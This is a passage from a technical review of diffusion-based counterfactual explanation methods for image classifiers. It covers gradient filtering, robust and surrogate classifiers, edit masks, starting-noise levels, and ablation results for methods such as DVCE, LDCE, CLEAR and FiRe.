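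*DiffRGD* (2026) does not need such an estimate. It assumes that noisy states lie on a sphere, as high-dimensional Gaussian noise nearly does. It removes the part of the gradient that points towards or away from the sphere's centre, takes a step, and then returns the state to the sphere. This keeps the overall amount of noise correct. But the method removes only one of the gradient's thousands of directions, so it would leave most adversarial patterns unchanged.

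Esmati and colleagues start from the conservation of probability. A generator's velocity field carries a cloud of noise samples along a path of densities $p_t$ that ends at the distribution of real images. Adding a guidance field $g$ leaves that path unchanged only if

$$\nabla\cdot g+g^\top\nabla\log p_t=0.$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot g$ measures how much the guidance locally spreads samples apart or squeezes them together, and the other term measures how much it moves them between less and more probable regions. The AdaMaG method weakens the part of the guidance parallel to the score. It also reduces the guidance strength towards the end of sampling, because the divergence provably grows without bound as the samples approach the data manifold. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 at a high guidance setting, AdaMaG lowered the FID from 52.7 to 40.8, though a tuned version of an older method, APG,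 reached 37.3.

AdaMaG was built for classifier-free guidance, which compares the generator's predictions with and without a text prompt and exaggerates the difference. Its base is the prompted flow, which already leads to the desired kind of picture. A counterfactual method usually starts from a generator without such a target. Exact conservation would then defeat the purpose, because the distribution of finished faces would stay the same and one face could start smiling only if another stopped.

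Weakening the part parallel to the score would also do little against a classifier's adversarial patterns. Off the manifold, the score points along the random noise in the current image. With 49,152 coordinates, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed pattern, with a typical cosine of about 0.005, so nearly all of the pattern would remain. Reducing the guidance near the end carries over more easily to counterfactual images, because the last few pushes get the least denoising.

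## Filtering the classifier's gradient, or doing without it

Sending the classifier's gradient back through the generator does not always remove enough of the gradient's off-manifold part. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, guided a pixel-space diffusion model this way with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. When they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the picture hardly changed, yet the classifier gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99. With a *robust* classifier, one trained to withstand adversarial attacks, the same procedure produced visible weevil features.

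Several methods therefore alter the gradient before it moves the image, and a few avoid the gradient altogether.

### What adversarial training does to a gradient

In adversarial training, each step finds a small change to every training image that makes the classifier wrong, then trains the classifier to label the changed images correctly. The gradients of the resulting robust classifiers tend to resemble the object in the picture, whereas an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like static. Following a robust classifier's gradient can even produce crude images without a generator. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the resemblance by the gradient's direction relative to the manifold.

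Split the gradient $g$ of the classifier's output into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. Now add a little random noise $u$ to the image, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The output changes by about $g^\top u$, and the average square of that change is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. If only the off-manifold part of the noise reaches the image, the average square is $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. Hence

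$$\frac{\text{squared response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{squared response to all noise}}=\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

The left side measures how sensitive the classifier is to off-manifold noise, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the manifold. For very small noise the two are equal, so a classifier that is insensitive to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies along the manifold. For the gradient $(1,10)$ from Section 2, the value is 100/101, or 99%, which is close to the worst possible.

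It is less obvious why adversarial training should lower this number, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue from a simpler form of robust training, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$ to the usual loss. This penalty is the sum of an on-manifold part, $\lambda\lVert g_{\text{on}}\rVert^2$, and an off-manifold part, $\lambda\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. A classifier needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ reduces accuracy. The training images do not vary in off-manifold directions, so $g_{\text{off}}$ can shrink without reducing accuracy. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first, though they say they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

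Their experiments do support it. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, using several kinds of robust training at many strengths, and estimated the manifold's local directions with an autoencoder. Without robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Past a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. The classifiers' gradients looked most like a diffusion model's when the robust training was of intermediate strength, so a more robust classifier does not always have a better gradient.

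Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier, one that knows the true probability of every label, is confined to the parts of the picture that carry information about the label. If the backgrounds in a set of cat and dog photographs have nothing to do with the animal, the gradient is zero on the background. But if every dog stood on grass, the gradient could be nonzero there, because the grass would carry information about the label.

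On this account, off-manifold sensitivity is a flaw of the trained classifier, not a feature of the task. But it is still part of how the classifier being explained behaves. Filtering the gradient therefore makes the counterfactual image easier to read but leaves out some of the classifier's behaviour.

A developer also cannot just train a robust version of the target classifier and explain that instead, because it would be a different model. Augustin and colleagues note that robust classifiers are not competitive in accuracy.

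### Projecting a robust gradient onto a cone

DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, keeps the target classifier and takes help from a separate robust one. At each step it computes the gradients of both classifiers for the target label. Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient, scaled to length 1, and $w$ the robust classifier's gradient. All directions within 30 degrees of $v$ form a cone. If $w$ lies inside the cone, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the closest direction on the cone's surface,

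$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,w_\perp\approx0.87\,v+0.5\,w_\perp,$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$, also scaled to length 1. Since $u$ is never more than 30 degrees from $v$, a small enough step along it raises the target classifier's score. It may lower the robust classifier's score, and DVCE accepts that.

The projection discards the part of the robust gradient that differs most from the target classifier's gradient. It also keeps most of the target classifier's noise, so DVCE still relies on the generator to remove it.

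The 30-degree angle is a compromise. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1 to 50 degrees. At 15 degrees or less, the edited images often showed no features of the target class, and from 30 degrees on they all did. A larger angle would also have worked, but it would have let the edit depart further from the classifier they meant to explain. This evidence comes from example pictures. Their user study and their comparison with other methods do not test the projection, because both used a robust target classifier, for which DVCE skips the cone.

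DVCE also needs a robust classifier trained for the same labels on similar images. Such classifiers exist for ImageNet, but a hospital with its own X-ray labels would have to train one. Later methods have also outperformed DVCE. In the comparison Zeng and colleagues published with CLEAR in 2026, DVCE flipped 57.8% of images between "sorrel" (a kind of horse) and "zebra", while CLEAR flipped 99.9%.

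### Attacking through a denoiser

ACE, the 2023 method of Jeanneret and colleagues, gets by without a second classifier. Let $F_\tau$ be the operation of adding noise to an image up to level $\tau$ and then denoising it. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) sets out, ACE runs its adversarial attack through this operation. The attack therefore works on the combined function $f(F_\tau(x))$ and follows the gradient

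$$\nabla_x f(F_\tau(x))=J_F^\top\,\nabla f,$$

where $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F_\tau$. As in Section 4, the factor $J_F^\top$ suppresses patterns that the denoiser erases. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the diffusion model as making the target classifier more robust. The target's weights stay the same, and the added robustness comes from the denoiser in front of it.

ACE discards whatever the denoiser erases, including adversarial noise and possibly real fine texture that the classifier relies on. A higher $\tau$ should erase more of both.

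How well this works depends on the images. Bender and colleagues measured ACE's *non-adversarial rate*, the share of successful edits that also flip the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the target classifier. An edit that exploits a quirk of the target's own weights should fail this test. ACE scored 98.0% on CelebA smiles and 80.4% on blond hair, but only 29.2% on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. On blond hair, it also flipped the target classifier's prediction for only 51% of the images. They remark that ACE's edited images are often hard to distinguish from the originals, which suggests that adversarial changes still get through the filter.

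### Comparing the gradient with the generator's own classifier

LDCE, the latent method of Farid and colleagues, takes its reference from the generator. Its diffusion model accepts a class label or a text prompt, such as "a photo of a smiling person", and can also run without one. Let $\epsilon_c$ be its noise prediction with the prompt and $\epsilon_{uc}$ its prediction without. By Bayes' rule, the difference $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_{uc}$ is proportional to the gradient that a classifier for the prompt would supply. Farid and colleagues call this the diffusion model's *implicit classifier*, which needs no extra training.

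LDCE compares the two gradients separately at each position of the latent grid. For position $i$ it computes the angle

$$\theta_i=\angle\big[(\nabla_z\mathcal L)_i,\;(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_{uc})_i\big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the target classifier's loss and $z$ is the noisy latent code. If the angle is below a threshold, the target classifier's gradient at that position stays as it is. If the angle is above it, LDCE sets the gradient there to zero. Farid and colleagues tuned the threshold by hand for each dataset, to between 45 and 55 degrees.

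With the 50-degree threshold that LDCE's text-prompted version uses on ImageNet, this test would remove about seven-eighths of the positions in a gradient of pure noise. Stable Diffusion's latent code has four numbers at each position, and in four dimensions a random direction falls within 50 degrees of a given one only about 12% of the time. The remaining positions would pass by chance, however, and LDCE rescales what is left of the gradient to a fixed overall length, so filtering makes an adversarial gradient sparser without reducing its overall strength.

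On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the filter improved the FID from 21.70 to 14.03 and the sFID from 27.10 to 19.25, but it cut the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips may not matter, because an unfiltered search gets part of its flip rate from adversarial edits, which count as successes but explain nothing. Farid and colleagues did not check how many of the lost flips were adversarial. The filter may also have removed sound evidence that the diffusion model does not associate with the class.

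### Smoothing the classifier

Filtering out off-manifold directions does not remove the classifier's local quirks along the manifold (Section 2). To smooth these out, SCE, the method of Bender and colleagues, trains a *surrogate*, a second network that imitates the target classifier's outputs, and follows the surrogate's gradient. In principle, one could instead average the classifier's own gradient over a neighbourhood of each image, but doing so thoroughly at every step would take too much computing.

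Several choices make the surrogate smoother than the original. It is trained on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images whose labels are blended in the same proportion (MixUp), with label smoothing to penalise extreme confidence. Its activation functions keep some slope where the usual ones go flat.

Bender and colleagues tested what each part of SCE contributes on a synthetic dataset of grey squares on plain backgrounds, in which only the square's brightness, the background's brightness and the square's two coordinates vary. SCE flipped 100% of the labels with the surrogate but only 2% with the target classifier's own gradient. This is probably due to the plateau effect that Theobald and colleagues found with handwritten digits (Section 2), which leaves the search with no gradient to follow. When the diffusion model was removed instead, SCE still flipped 48.5% of the labels,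 but fewer than half of those flips also worked on an imitation of the classifier.

These squares are an extreme case. On CelebA smiles, where an ordinary gradient already works, SCE flipped 81% of images, while ACE flipped 99% and DiME 100%. Smoothing may not be the only reason for SCE's lower rate, because SCE also differs from ACE and DiME in other ways.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) moves the method into the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, which removes the need to train a generator for each dataset. It also compares several gradient sources while keeping the rest of the method the same. On CelebA hair colour, the target classifier's raw gradient gave a non-adversarial rate of 44.4%, while the surrogate's gradient gave 86.7%.

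The comparison favours the surrogate because the network used for judging was made with the same smoothing method. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the target classifier's own gradient over several noisy copies of the image, gives a fairer indication. It reached 80.0%, most of the improvement, without a surrogate. Integrated gradients, which averages along a path from a reference image to the real one, reached only 55.4%. So averaging over nearby images seems to help, whichever network supplies the gradient.

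Zeid and Bender do not report ordinary flip rates, but their figures set an upper limit on them. For hair colour with the surrogate, 72.0% of all images flip the smoothed judge, as do 86.7% of the images that successfully flip the target classifier. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the target classifier's label flipped for at most 83% of the images. With the raw gradient, the limit is 63%. For smiles, the same division gives at most 71%, well below the 99% or more that MaskDiME and CLEAR reach on the CelebA-HQ version of that task.

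Smoothing discards narrow features of the classifier's response, so a smooth surrogate may miss a small, unusual pattern that the classifier reacts to sharply. That did not happen in a test where Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to CelebA images so that it coincided with smiling. Retraining the classifier with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of its errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE's. However, the tag was common in the training data, so the surrogate had many examples to learn it from.

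### Weakening only what opposes the generator

CLEAR, the latent flow-matching method of Zeng and colleagues, compares the classifier's push with the generator's current direction of travel. Let $v$ now be the velocity that the generator predicts for the latent code, and let $u$ be the *classifier force*, the direction that lowers the classification loss fastest. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, CLEAR leaves $u$ alone. If it is more, part of the force pushes the code backwards along its path. CLEAR then splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along the line of $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it, and computes

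$$\beta=\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{\tau}\Big),\qquad \hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel.$$

CLEAR removes a share $\beta$ of the opposing part. This share grows with the conflict and reaches 1 when the cosine falls to $-\tau$. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to ACE's noise level.) With the default $\tau=0.5$, CLEAR removes the whole opposing part when the two directions are at least 120 degrees apart.

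For example, take $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(-0.28,\,0.96)$. Both have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.28$. Then $\beta=0.28/0.5=0.56$, and 44% of the opposing part survives:

$$\hat u=(0,\,0.96)+0.44\times(-0.28,\,0)\approx(-0.12,\,0.96).$$

CLEAR scales this force so that its length is at most that of $v$ and adds it to the velocity, which gives about $(0.87,\,0.99)$. The full force would give $(0.72,\,0.96)$, and the code would move towards a clean image more slowly. Removing the opposing part entirely would give $(1,\,1)$.

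Removing the entire part of the classifier's gradient that opposes the generator's velocity can also remove the edit the user asked for. Suppose the original face is smiling and the target label is "not smiling". The generator starts from a partly noised version of that face and tends to restore the smile, so a gradient that removes the smile has to oppose the velocity.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on smiles in CelebA-HQ. The table lists their results from no removal to complete removal. Its last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed, as measured by a separate network.

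| Treatment of the opposing part | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 4.47 | 99.7% | 2.16 |
| Attenuate, $\tau=1$ | 4.28 | 99.7% | 1.71 |
| Attenuate, $\tau=0.5$ (default) | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| Attenuate, $\tau=0.25$ | 2.54 | 95.2% | 1.33 |
| Remove all of it | 3.66 | 95.6% | 1.63 |

The default setting halves the FID and loses almost no flips, a much better trade-off than LDCE's filter gives. The size of the improvement is puzzling, because the correction seems to have been small. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept 83.3% to 88.8% of the opposing part. If that is typical of single steps, the cosine was only about $-0.06$ to $-0.08$, so the force was nearly perpendicular to the velocity and the correction would have removed around 1% of the force's length. A few steps with much stronger conflict may account for most of the effect. Part of the improvement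 could also be chance, since the table has one figure per setting for a single task, and the default is the best setting on that task.

Zeng and colleagues found that conflicts between the classifier and the generator became more frequent but weaker towards the end. They had expected the two to agree more as the target features appeared. On ImageNet the conflicts were strongest at the start, when a horse has to become a zebra, and on faces they peaked midway.

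CLEAR's correction, like AdaMaG's (Section 4), acts along a single direction. Nearly all of a fixed adversarial pattern therefore remains unchanged in $u_\perp$, so the correction doesn't really filter such patterns out. CLEAR relies on the decoder, the generator and its mask to do that, and the FID and flip rate cannot show whether they are enough.

### Does a filtered edit still explain the target classifier?

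With any filter that uses a second model, the edited picture may show what that model responds to, even though the reader takes it as evidence about the target classifier.

Farid and colleagues made this criticism of DVCE. They measured the angle between the target and robust gradients while DVCE edited 100 images, and 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60 degrees apart, so the robust gradient almost never fell inside the 30-degree cone. They then ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone. They found the results very similar to DVCE's normal output in the examples they show, and concluded that such pictures cannot reveal which features the target classifier uses.

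*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), which introduced ECED, also says that DVCE relies primarily on the robust gradient when the target and robust gradients disagree. Read literally, DVCE's formula contradicts this, because it combines 0.87 parts target gradient with 0.5 parts robust gradient. But the robust gradient may well produce most of the visible change, since the target gradient on its own hardly changed the ladybug.

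Augustin and colleagues anticipated this worry, and their main reply is that every step raises the target classifier's score. That is true, but an adversarial edit also raises the score, and so would a realistic weevil produced with the robust classifier and overlaid with invisible noise. They also explained three ordinary classifiers with three different robust ones and found that swapping the robust classifier changed the pictures no more than a new random seed did. This is weak evidence, because robust classifiers trained on the same photographs may have learned similar features.

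Another experiment by Augustin and colleagues provides a better defence, showing that the target classifier has some influence on what DVCE draws, at least in a few images. When the robust network is itself the target, edits towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, add text to the picture. DVCE's standard setup uses this same network for the cone, but the text did not appear when they explained two ordinary classifiers. It should have appeared if the robust network controlled everything visible. Nobody has measured how much influence the target classifier has.

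LDCE is less exposed to its reference model's influence, because that model can only remove parts of the target model's gradient. Where the two gradients disagree, LDCE inserts zeros instead of the implicit classifier's gradient. Farid and colleagues therefore maintain that "the target model is the driving factor for the changes". They later softened their claim about the filter, from *eliminating* confounding elements such as an auxiliary classifier in the 2023 preprint to *substantially diminishing* them in the published version.

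The softer wording is right, because deletion can also mislead. Take the X-ray classifier from Section 2 that relies on the grain of one hospital's scanner. A diffusion model prompted with "enlarged heart" is unlikely to associate that grain with the prompt, so LDCE would probably delete the gradient that points to it. The remaining gradient would still come from the target classifier, but the image it produced would show an enlarged heart. A filter based on what a class should look like is most likely to fail when the classifier has learned something it shouldn't have, and finding such errors is often the reason for asking for an explanation.

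SCE's surrogate has an advantage here because it learns from the target classifier's own outputs and can learn the same flaws. SCE also keeps checking the target classifier and stops only when that classifier's label has flipped, so errors in the surrogate can add steps or make the edit less direct, but they can't produce a false success. ACE and CLEAR use no class-specific reference, so they build in no assumption about how a smile or an enlarged heart should look. They can still lose any feature that their generators draw badly.

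### Explainers that need only predictions

A surrogate learns from the classifier's outputs, so a method that uses one could in principle explain a classifier whose gradient is unavailable. This can happen, for example, when a company sells access to a classifier without releasing its weights, or when the classifier has no gradient to compute.

*Global Counterfactual Directions*, the method of Sobieski and Biecek, does something similar on a smaller scale, using a small network that approximates the classifier's response to changes in an image's semantic code (Section 2). It misses details such as fine texture, which the code doesn't capture.

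TIME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) uses the text input of Stable Diffusion. It groups images by the label the target classifier gives them and learns an artificial word for each group, a set of numbers that makes Stable Diffusion produce images like those in the group. To edit an image, it runs Stable Diffusion backwards to a noisy state using the word for the current label, then forwards again using the word for the target label. The classifier supplies only labels, so TIME doesn't need its gradient. Zeid and Bender object that preparing TIME takes several stages of fine-tuning for each task.

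LeapFactual (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional flow matching, in which the velocity network also takes a label as input. If the labels are the target classifier's predictions, the network learns to generate the images that go with each prediction, and editing an image requires only changing the label. Zeng and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend on the classifier's internal workings.

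On the usual measures, Bender and colleagues rate TIME and Global Counterfactual Directions below methods that use the gradient. Zeng and colleagues collected figures for CelebA-HQ that show how large the gap is for TIME.

| | TIME, smile | CLEAR, smile | TIME, age | CLEAR, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 97.1% | 99.6% | 89.9% | 100% |
| FID | 10.98 | 2.18 | 20.9 | 4.11 |
| Same person, according to a face-recognition network | 96.6% | 100% | 79.3% | 100% |
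| Attributes changed | 2.97 | 1.30 | 4.19 | 1.38 |

The loss in flip rate is small for smiles and moderate for age. The damage to the rest of the picture is greater. After one age edit in five, the face-recognition network no longer matched the face to the original. Some of the difference arises because CLEAR copies the original pixels back outside its mask, but the way TIME learns probably matters too. A gradient measures how the classifier's output responds to a change, whereas a word learned from sorted photographs captures everything that tends to differ between the groups, whether or not the classifier responds to it. If people the classifier labels "old" wear glasses more often, the word for "old" will tend to add glasses. A developer who sees grey hair and glasses appear together cannot tell from that picture whether the glasses affected the label.

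## Limiting the edit: region, strength and stopping point

To test whether a person's glasses affected the label, a developer can restrict the edit to another region, such as the hair. If the label still flips, changing the glasses wasn't necessary to flip it. This restriction is hard to guarantee with latent methods, because holding part of the latent code fixed does not keep the corresponding part of the image unchanged.

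### Why pixels change outside the region

Encoding and decoding alone slightly alter fine details, such as single hairs or small lettering, all over the picture.

The latent grid is also coarse. In the standard Stable Diffusion autoencoder, each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and the decoder's layers overlap, so changing one cell also affects neighbouring blocks. A mask drawn in pixels therefore has to become a mask over cells. CLEAR averages the pixel mask over each block, which gives every cell a weight between 0 and 1. If $m$ is the grid of weights, $v$ the generator's velocity and $\alpha\hat u$ the scaled classifier force from Section 5, the code moves with velocity

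$$v+m\odot\alpha\hat u,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. Suppose the region covers 24 of the 64 pixels in a block. The cell then receives 37.5% of the force, and that force changes the whole block, including the 40 pixels outside the region.

The generator also introduces changes. Outside the region, CLEAR follows the generator's unguided velocity from the noisy code back to a clean one, so the background is plausible but may differ from the original.

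Zeng and colleagues measured the total change outside the region on CelebA-HQ smiles by leaving out CLEAR's final repair. The mean squared error was 0.011, which is a typical error of about 13 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. They attribute this error to the autoencoder, but it must also include whatever the generator redrew.

### Repairing the background

*ECED* repairs the background by adapting the decoder to each photograph. Its paper, *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, builds on an editing technique called blended latent diffusion, which fine-tunes the decoder after every generated picture. ECED generates dozens of pictures on the way to one explanation, so it does the fine-tuning once, before the edit begins. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the editable region and 0 outside, it minimises

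$$\big\lVert(1-M)\odot\big(x-D_\theta(z)\big)\big\rVert$$

over 500 steps. The code $z$ combines the original code inside the region with a separate background code outside it, and ECED adjusts both the background code and the decoder's weights $\theta$. It adds a trace of noise to $z$ before decoding, because the codes that its diffusion model later produces contain the same trace.

The repair is only approximate. Over 100 images, the mean squared error in the background was 0.0050 after the fine-tuning and 0.0081 in the finished counterfactuals. Some drift is expected because ECED tunes the decoder before the region is edited, and the edited cells then affect pixels across the border. The paper doesn't report the error for the untuned decoder, so it is hard to tell how much the 500 steps reduced it.

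CLEAR copies the original pixels back instead:

$$x'=M\odot D(z')+(1-M)\odot x.$$

Copying the original pixels back outside the region makes the error there zero by construction. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, copying also lowered the FID from 3.52 to 2.18, though copied pixels make that score look better than it should. The flip rate was 99.6% with or without copying, so the background errors had little effect on the label. Copying can leave a visible seam at the edge of the region, even though the error outside it is zero.

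CLEAR also pastes the original background into the clean-image estimate at every step, before the classifier receives it. If it copied the background only at the end, the classifier would guide the edit using a different picture from the final one. Leaving out the pasting at each step did more damage than any other change to the region controls, raising the FID to 9.74 and the average number of facial attributes changed from 1.30 to 3.07. Applying the classifier force to all cells instead of weighting it by $m$ gave an FID of 6.42 and a flip rate of 92.8%, probably because part of the edit formed outside the region and the final copy erased it.

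### Choosing the region

A mask also weakens the classifier's influence on the edit. The ECED paper proves that setting the gradient to zero outside the region leaves a direction less than 90 degrees from the full gradient, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. If the region contains a share $q$ of the gradient's squared length, the cosine of that angle is $\sqrt q$, and a step with the same learning rate lowers the loss only $q$ times as much. For $q=0.25$, the angle is 60 degrees and each step lowers the loss a quarter as much. A good region contains most of the gradient in a small area.

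The methods differ in how they find such a region and in whether they let it move.

| Method | Space | Source of the region | When it changes | Share of the picture selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB | pixel | Integrated gradients, a segmentation model or the user | Never | 10–30% in the automatic version |
| ECED | latent | Score-CAM map for the original label | Never | Varies, set by a threshold |
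| MaskDiME | pixel | Gradient of the classification loss | Every step | 5% for smiles, 10% for other tasks |
| FiRe | pixel | Smoothed gradient of the target score | Grows with every update | 5% for smiles, 12% for age, 20% for X-rays |
| CLEAR | latent | Grad-CAM map for the target label | Every step | 5% for smiles, 12% for age, 30% for ImageNet |

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) introduces RCSB, which treats the edit as inpainting, or filling a gap in a picture. Its generator was trained on pairs of damaged and complete photographs, so everything outside the region stays clean throughout and gives the classifier a normal context.

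To choose the region automatically, RCSB computes integrated gradients, which score each pixel's contribution to the current label. Keeping the top 5% of pixels in a photograph of a squirrel gave scattered dots. Sobieski and colleagues therefore divide the picture into square cells, add up the absolute scores in each, and keep the cells with the highest totals. With cells of 16 by 16 pixels, the region fell on the squirrel's head.

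They also compared 11 kinds of heat map on the sorrel and zebra images, with everything else fixed. Flip rates ranged from 86.0% to 98.4%. Integrated gradients reached 97.4% and Grad-CAM 87.1%. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the classifier. CLEAR also uses Grad-CAM but flips 99.9% of the same kind of images, perhaps because it edits a larger region and recomputes the map as the picture changes.

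Guo and colleagues tested the value of a moving region directly, using MaskDiME on CelebA smiles.

| Version of MaskDiME | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guidance, no mask | 15.94 | 100% | 5.71 |
| Strong guidance, fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% | 2.98 |
| Strong guidance, adaptive masks | 0.71 | 100% | 2.78 |

Most of the reduction in unrelated changes comes from using a mask, whether fixed or moving. Letting the mask move hardly affects the number of attributes changed, but it lowers the FID a lot. A smile widens the mouth and lifts the cheeks, so a mask taken from the unsmiling face no longer fits by halfway through the edit. Guo and colleagues found that with the fixed mask, abnormal changes accumulated near a corner of the mouth.

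MaskDiME uses two masks at each step. The larger one limits changes to the noisy state, and the smaller one, with a quarter or half as many selected pixels, limits changes to the clean image. With a single mask, the clean image soon resembled the target class, so the classifier's gradient weakened and the terms that penalise distance from the original outweighed it. The smaller mask prevents this by keeping more of the original in the clean image. Adding it left the FID at 0.71 and raised COUT from 0.81 to 0.87. COUT ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when pasting in only the most heavily changed pixels is enough to move the classifier to the target label.

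A moving region isn't always better than a fixed one. On the sorrel and zebra images, RCSB's fixed region gives an FID of 8.0, compared with 24.3 for CLEAR and 32.5 for MaskDiME, although RCSB also flips fewer labels (94.7%, against more than 99% for the other two). Guo and colleagues say that noisy gradients can misplace MaskDiME's masks on datasets with many classes. Turning a horse into a zebra also mostly changes the coat and not the outline, so there is less need for the region to move. The methods use different generators and region sizes, which could also explain much of the FID gap.

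### Remembering earlier regions

FiRe needs a region that takes earlier updates into account because it applies all its updates to the same noisy state, which starts as the photograph mixed with 40% noise. The edit builds up in that state, whereas a denoising run passes through each noise level only once.

At every update, FiRe resets the noisy state outside the mask to its starting value. If a recomputed mask dropped the left corner of the mouth, the reset would wipe out a half-finished smile on that side. FiRe avoids this by adding each new region to all the earlier ones:

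$$M_{\text{hard}}^{k}=M_{\text{hard}}^{k-1}\cup M_{\text{new}}^{k}.$$

A second mask with blurred edges, made from the newest region only, controls which changes appear in the clean image.

Zeng and colleagues built FiRe up piece by piece on CelebA-HQ smiles.

| Version of FiRe | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing noise level, no mask | 31.49 | 42.2 | 90.3% |
| Fixed noise level, no mask | 19.13 | 30.2 | 95.2% |
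| With masks in MaskDiME's style | 9.41 | 25.8 | 93.7% |
| With FiRe's masks | 3.97 | 24.3 | 99.9% |
| With adaptive guidance added | 3.47 | 22.9 | 99.9% |
| With early stopping added | 1.98 | 17.9 | 99.9% |

The memory clearly helps the flip rate, which is 6.2 points higher with FiRe's masks than with the MaskDiME-style ones. Its effect on realism is less certain, since the FID falls by more than half but the sFID falls only from 25.8 to 24.3.

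FiRe and CLEAR both keep only the largest connected patch of each new region. This removes stray dots, but it can also remove areas the classifier uses. If a classifier predicts age from the hair and the skin around the mouth, the largest patch may contain only one of them. FiRe can add the other at a later update, whereas CLEAR would have to drop the first to include it. MaskDiME and RCSB allow separate patches.

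### How much noise to start with

The amount of noise added at the start limits how far the edit can depart from the photograph. CLEAR and FiRe measure this amount in opposite directions, so CLEAR's starting time of 0.6 and FiRe's noise level of 0.4 both mean a mix of 60% photograph and 40% noise. The table puts the two sets of results for CelebA-HQ smiles on the same scale.

| Noise at the start | CLEAR: FID | CLEAR: flip rate | CLEAR: attributes changed | FiRe: FID | FiRe: flip rate | FiRe: attributes changed |
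|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.40 | 86.4% | 1.42 | 5.37 | 87.3% | 3.16 |
| 40% (default) | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 | 1.98 | 99.9% | 1.22 |
| 60% | 5.42 | 99.9% | 3.27 | 8.14 | 99.9% | 1.78 |
| 80% | – | – | – | 12.6 | 99.9% | 2.20 |

Both methods do best at a noise setting of 40%, although one adds noise to latent codes and the other to pixels. More than one edit in eight fails when there is too little noise. Too much noise flips nearly every label but makes the generator redraw more of the face than it should.

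FiRe changes the most attributes at 20% noise, even though these edits start close to the photograph. Edits that do not succeed early continue to the later updates, where stronger guidance may force changes that have little to do with smiling.

For CLEAR, the starting noise also changes the total amount of guidance. Each step adds the classifier force multiplied by the step's length, and the lengths add up to the share of noise at the start. Going from 40% to 60% noise therefore increases total guidance by about half, as does raising the guidance scale from 8 to 12. The resulting FIDs are nearly the same, at 5.42 for the extra noise and 5.82 for the higher scale. The apparent damage from noise in CLEAR may therefore come mostly from too much guidance. FiRe's update sizes do not depend on the noise level, so its figures are the better guide to the effect of noise alone.

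### Strength, region size and number of steps

Zeng and colleagues also varied CLEAR's other settings one at a time on the same task.

| CLEAR setting | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (guidance scale 8, region 5%) | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| Guidance scale 4 | 2.21 | 93.5% | 1.30 |
| Guidance scale 12 | 5.82 | 99.7% | 3.40 |
| Region 3% | 2.12 | 88.0% | 1.29 |
| Region 8% | 2.63 | 99.6% | 1.48 |

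Too much guidance does more harm here than too little. Raising the guidance scale from 8 to 12 adds only 0.1 points to the flip rate but more than doubles both the FID and the number of attributes changed. CLEAR caps the force (Section 5), so a higher scale can only matter at steps where the force is below the cap. The large effect suggests that there are many such steps.

A region that is too large does less harm than one that is too small. A region of 3% covers about 31 of the 1,024 latent cells before CLEAR widens its border, which is evidently too few for some smiles. A region of 5% covers about 51. At 8%, the edit spreads a little but remains usable. RCSB shows the same trade-off on the sorrel and zebra images, where enlarging the region from 20% to 30% of the picture raised the flip rate from 97.4% to 99.7% and the sFID from 17.4 to 20.4. In a test of ECED on 100 images, raising the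 threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 shrank the region and cut the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

Adding steps in CLEAR makes each step shorter, so it does not increase the total guidance, but CLEAR recomputes the gradient and the region more often. This explains why 10 steps are too few and why using more than 20 does not raise the flip rate (Section 3).

In FiRe, the maximum number of updates $K$ does affect the strength. After the first update, which uses 30% of the base strength $\eta$, the strength is

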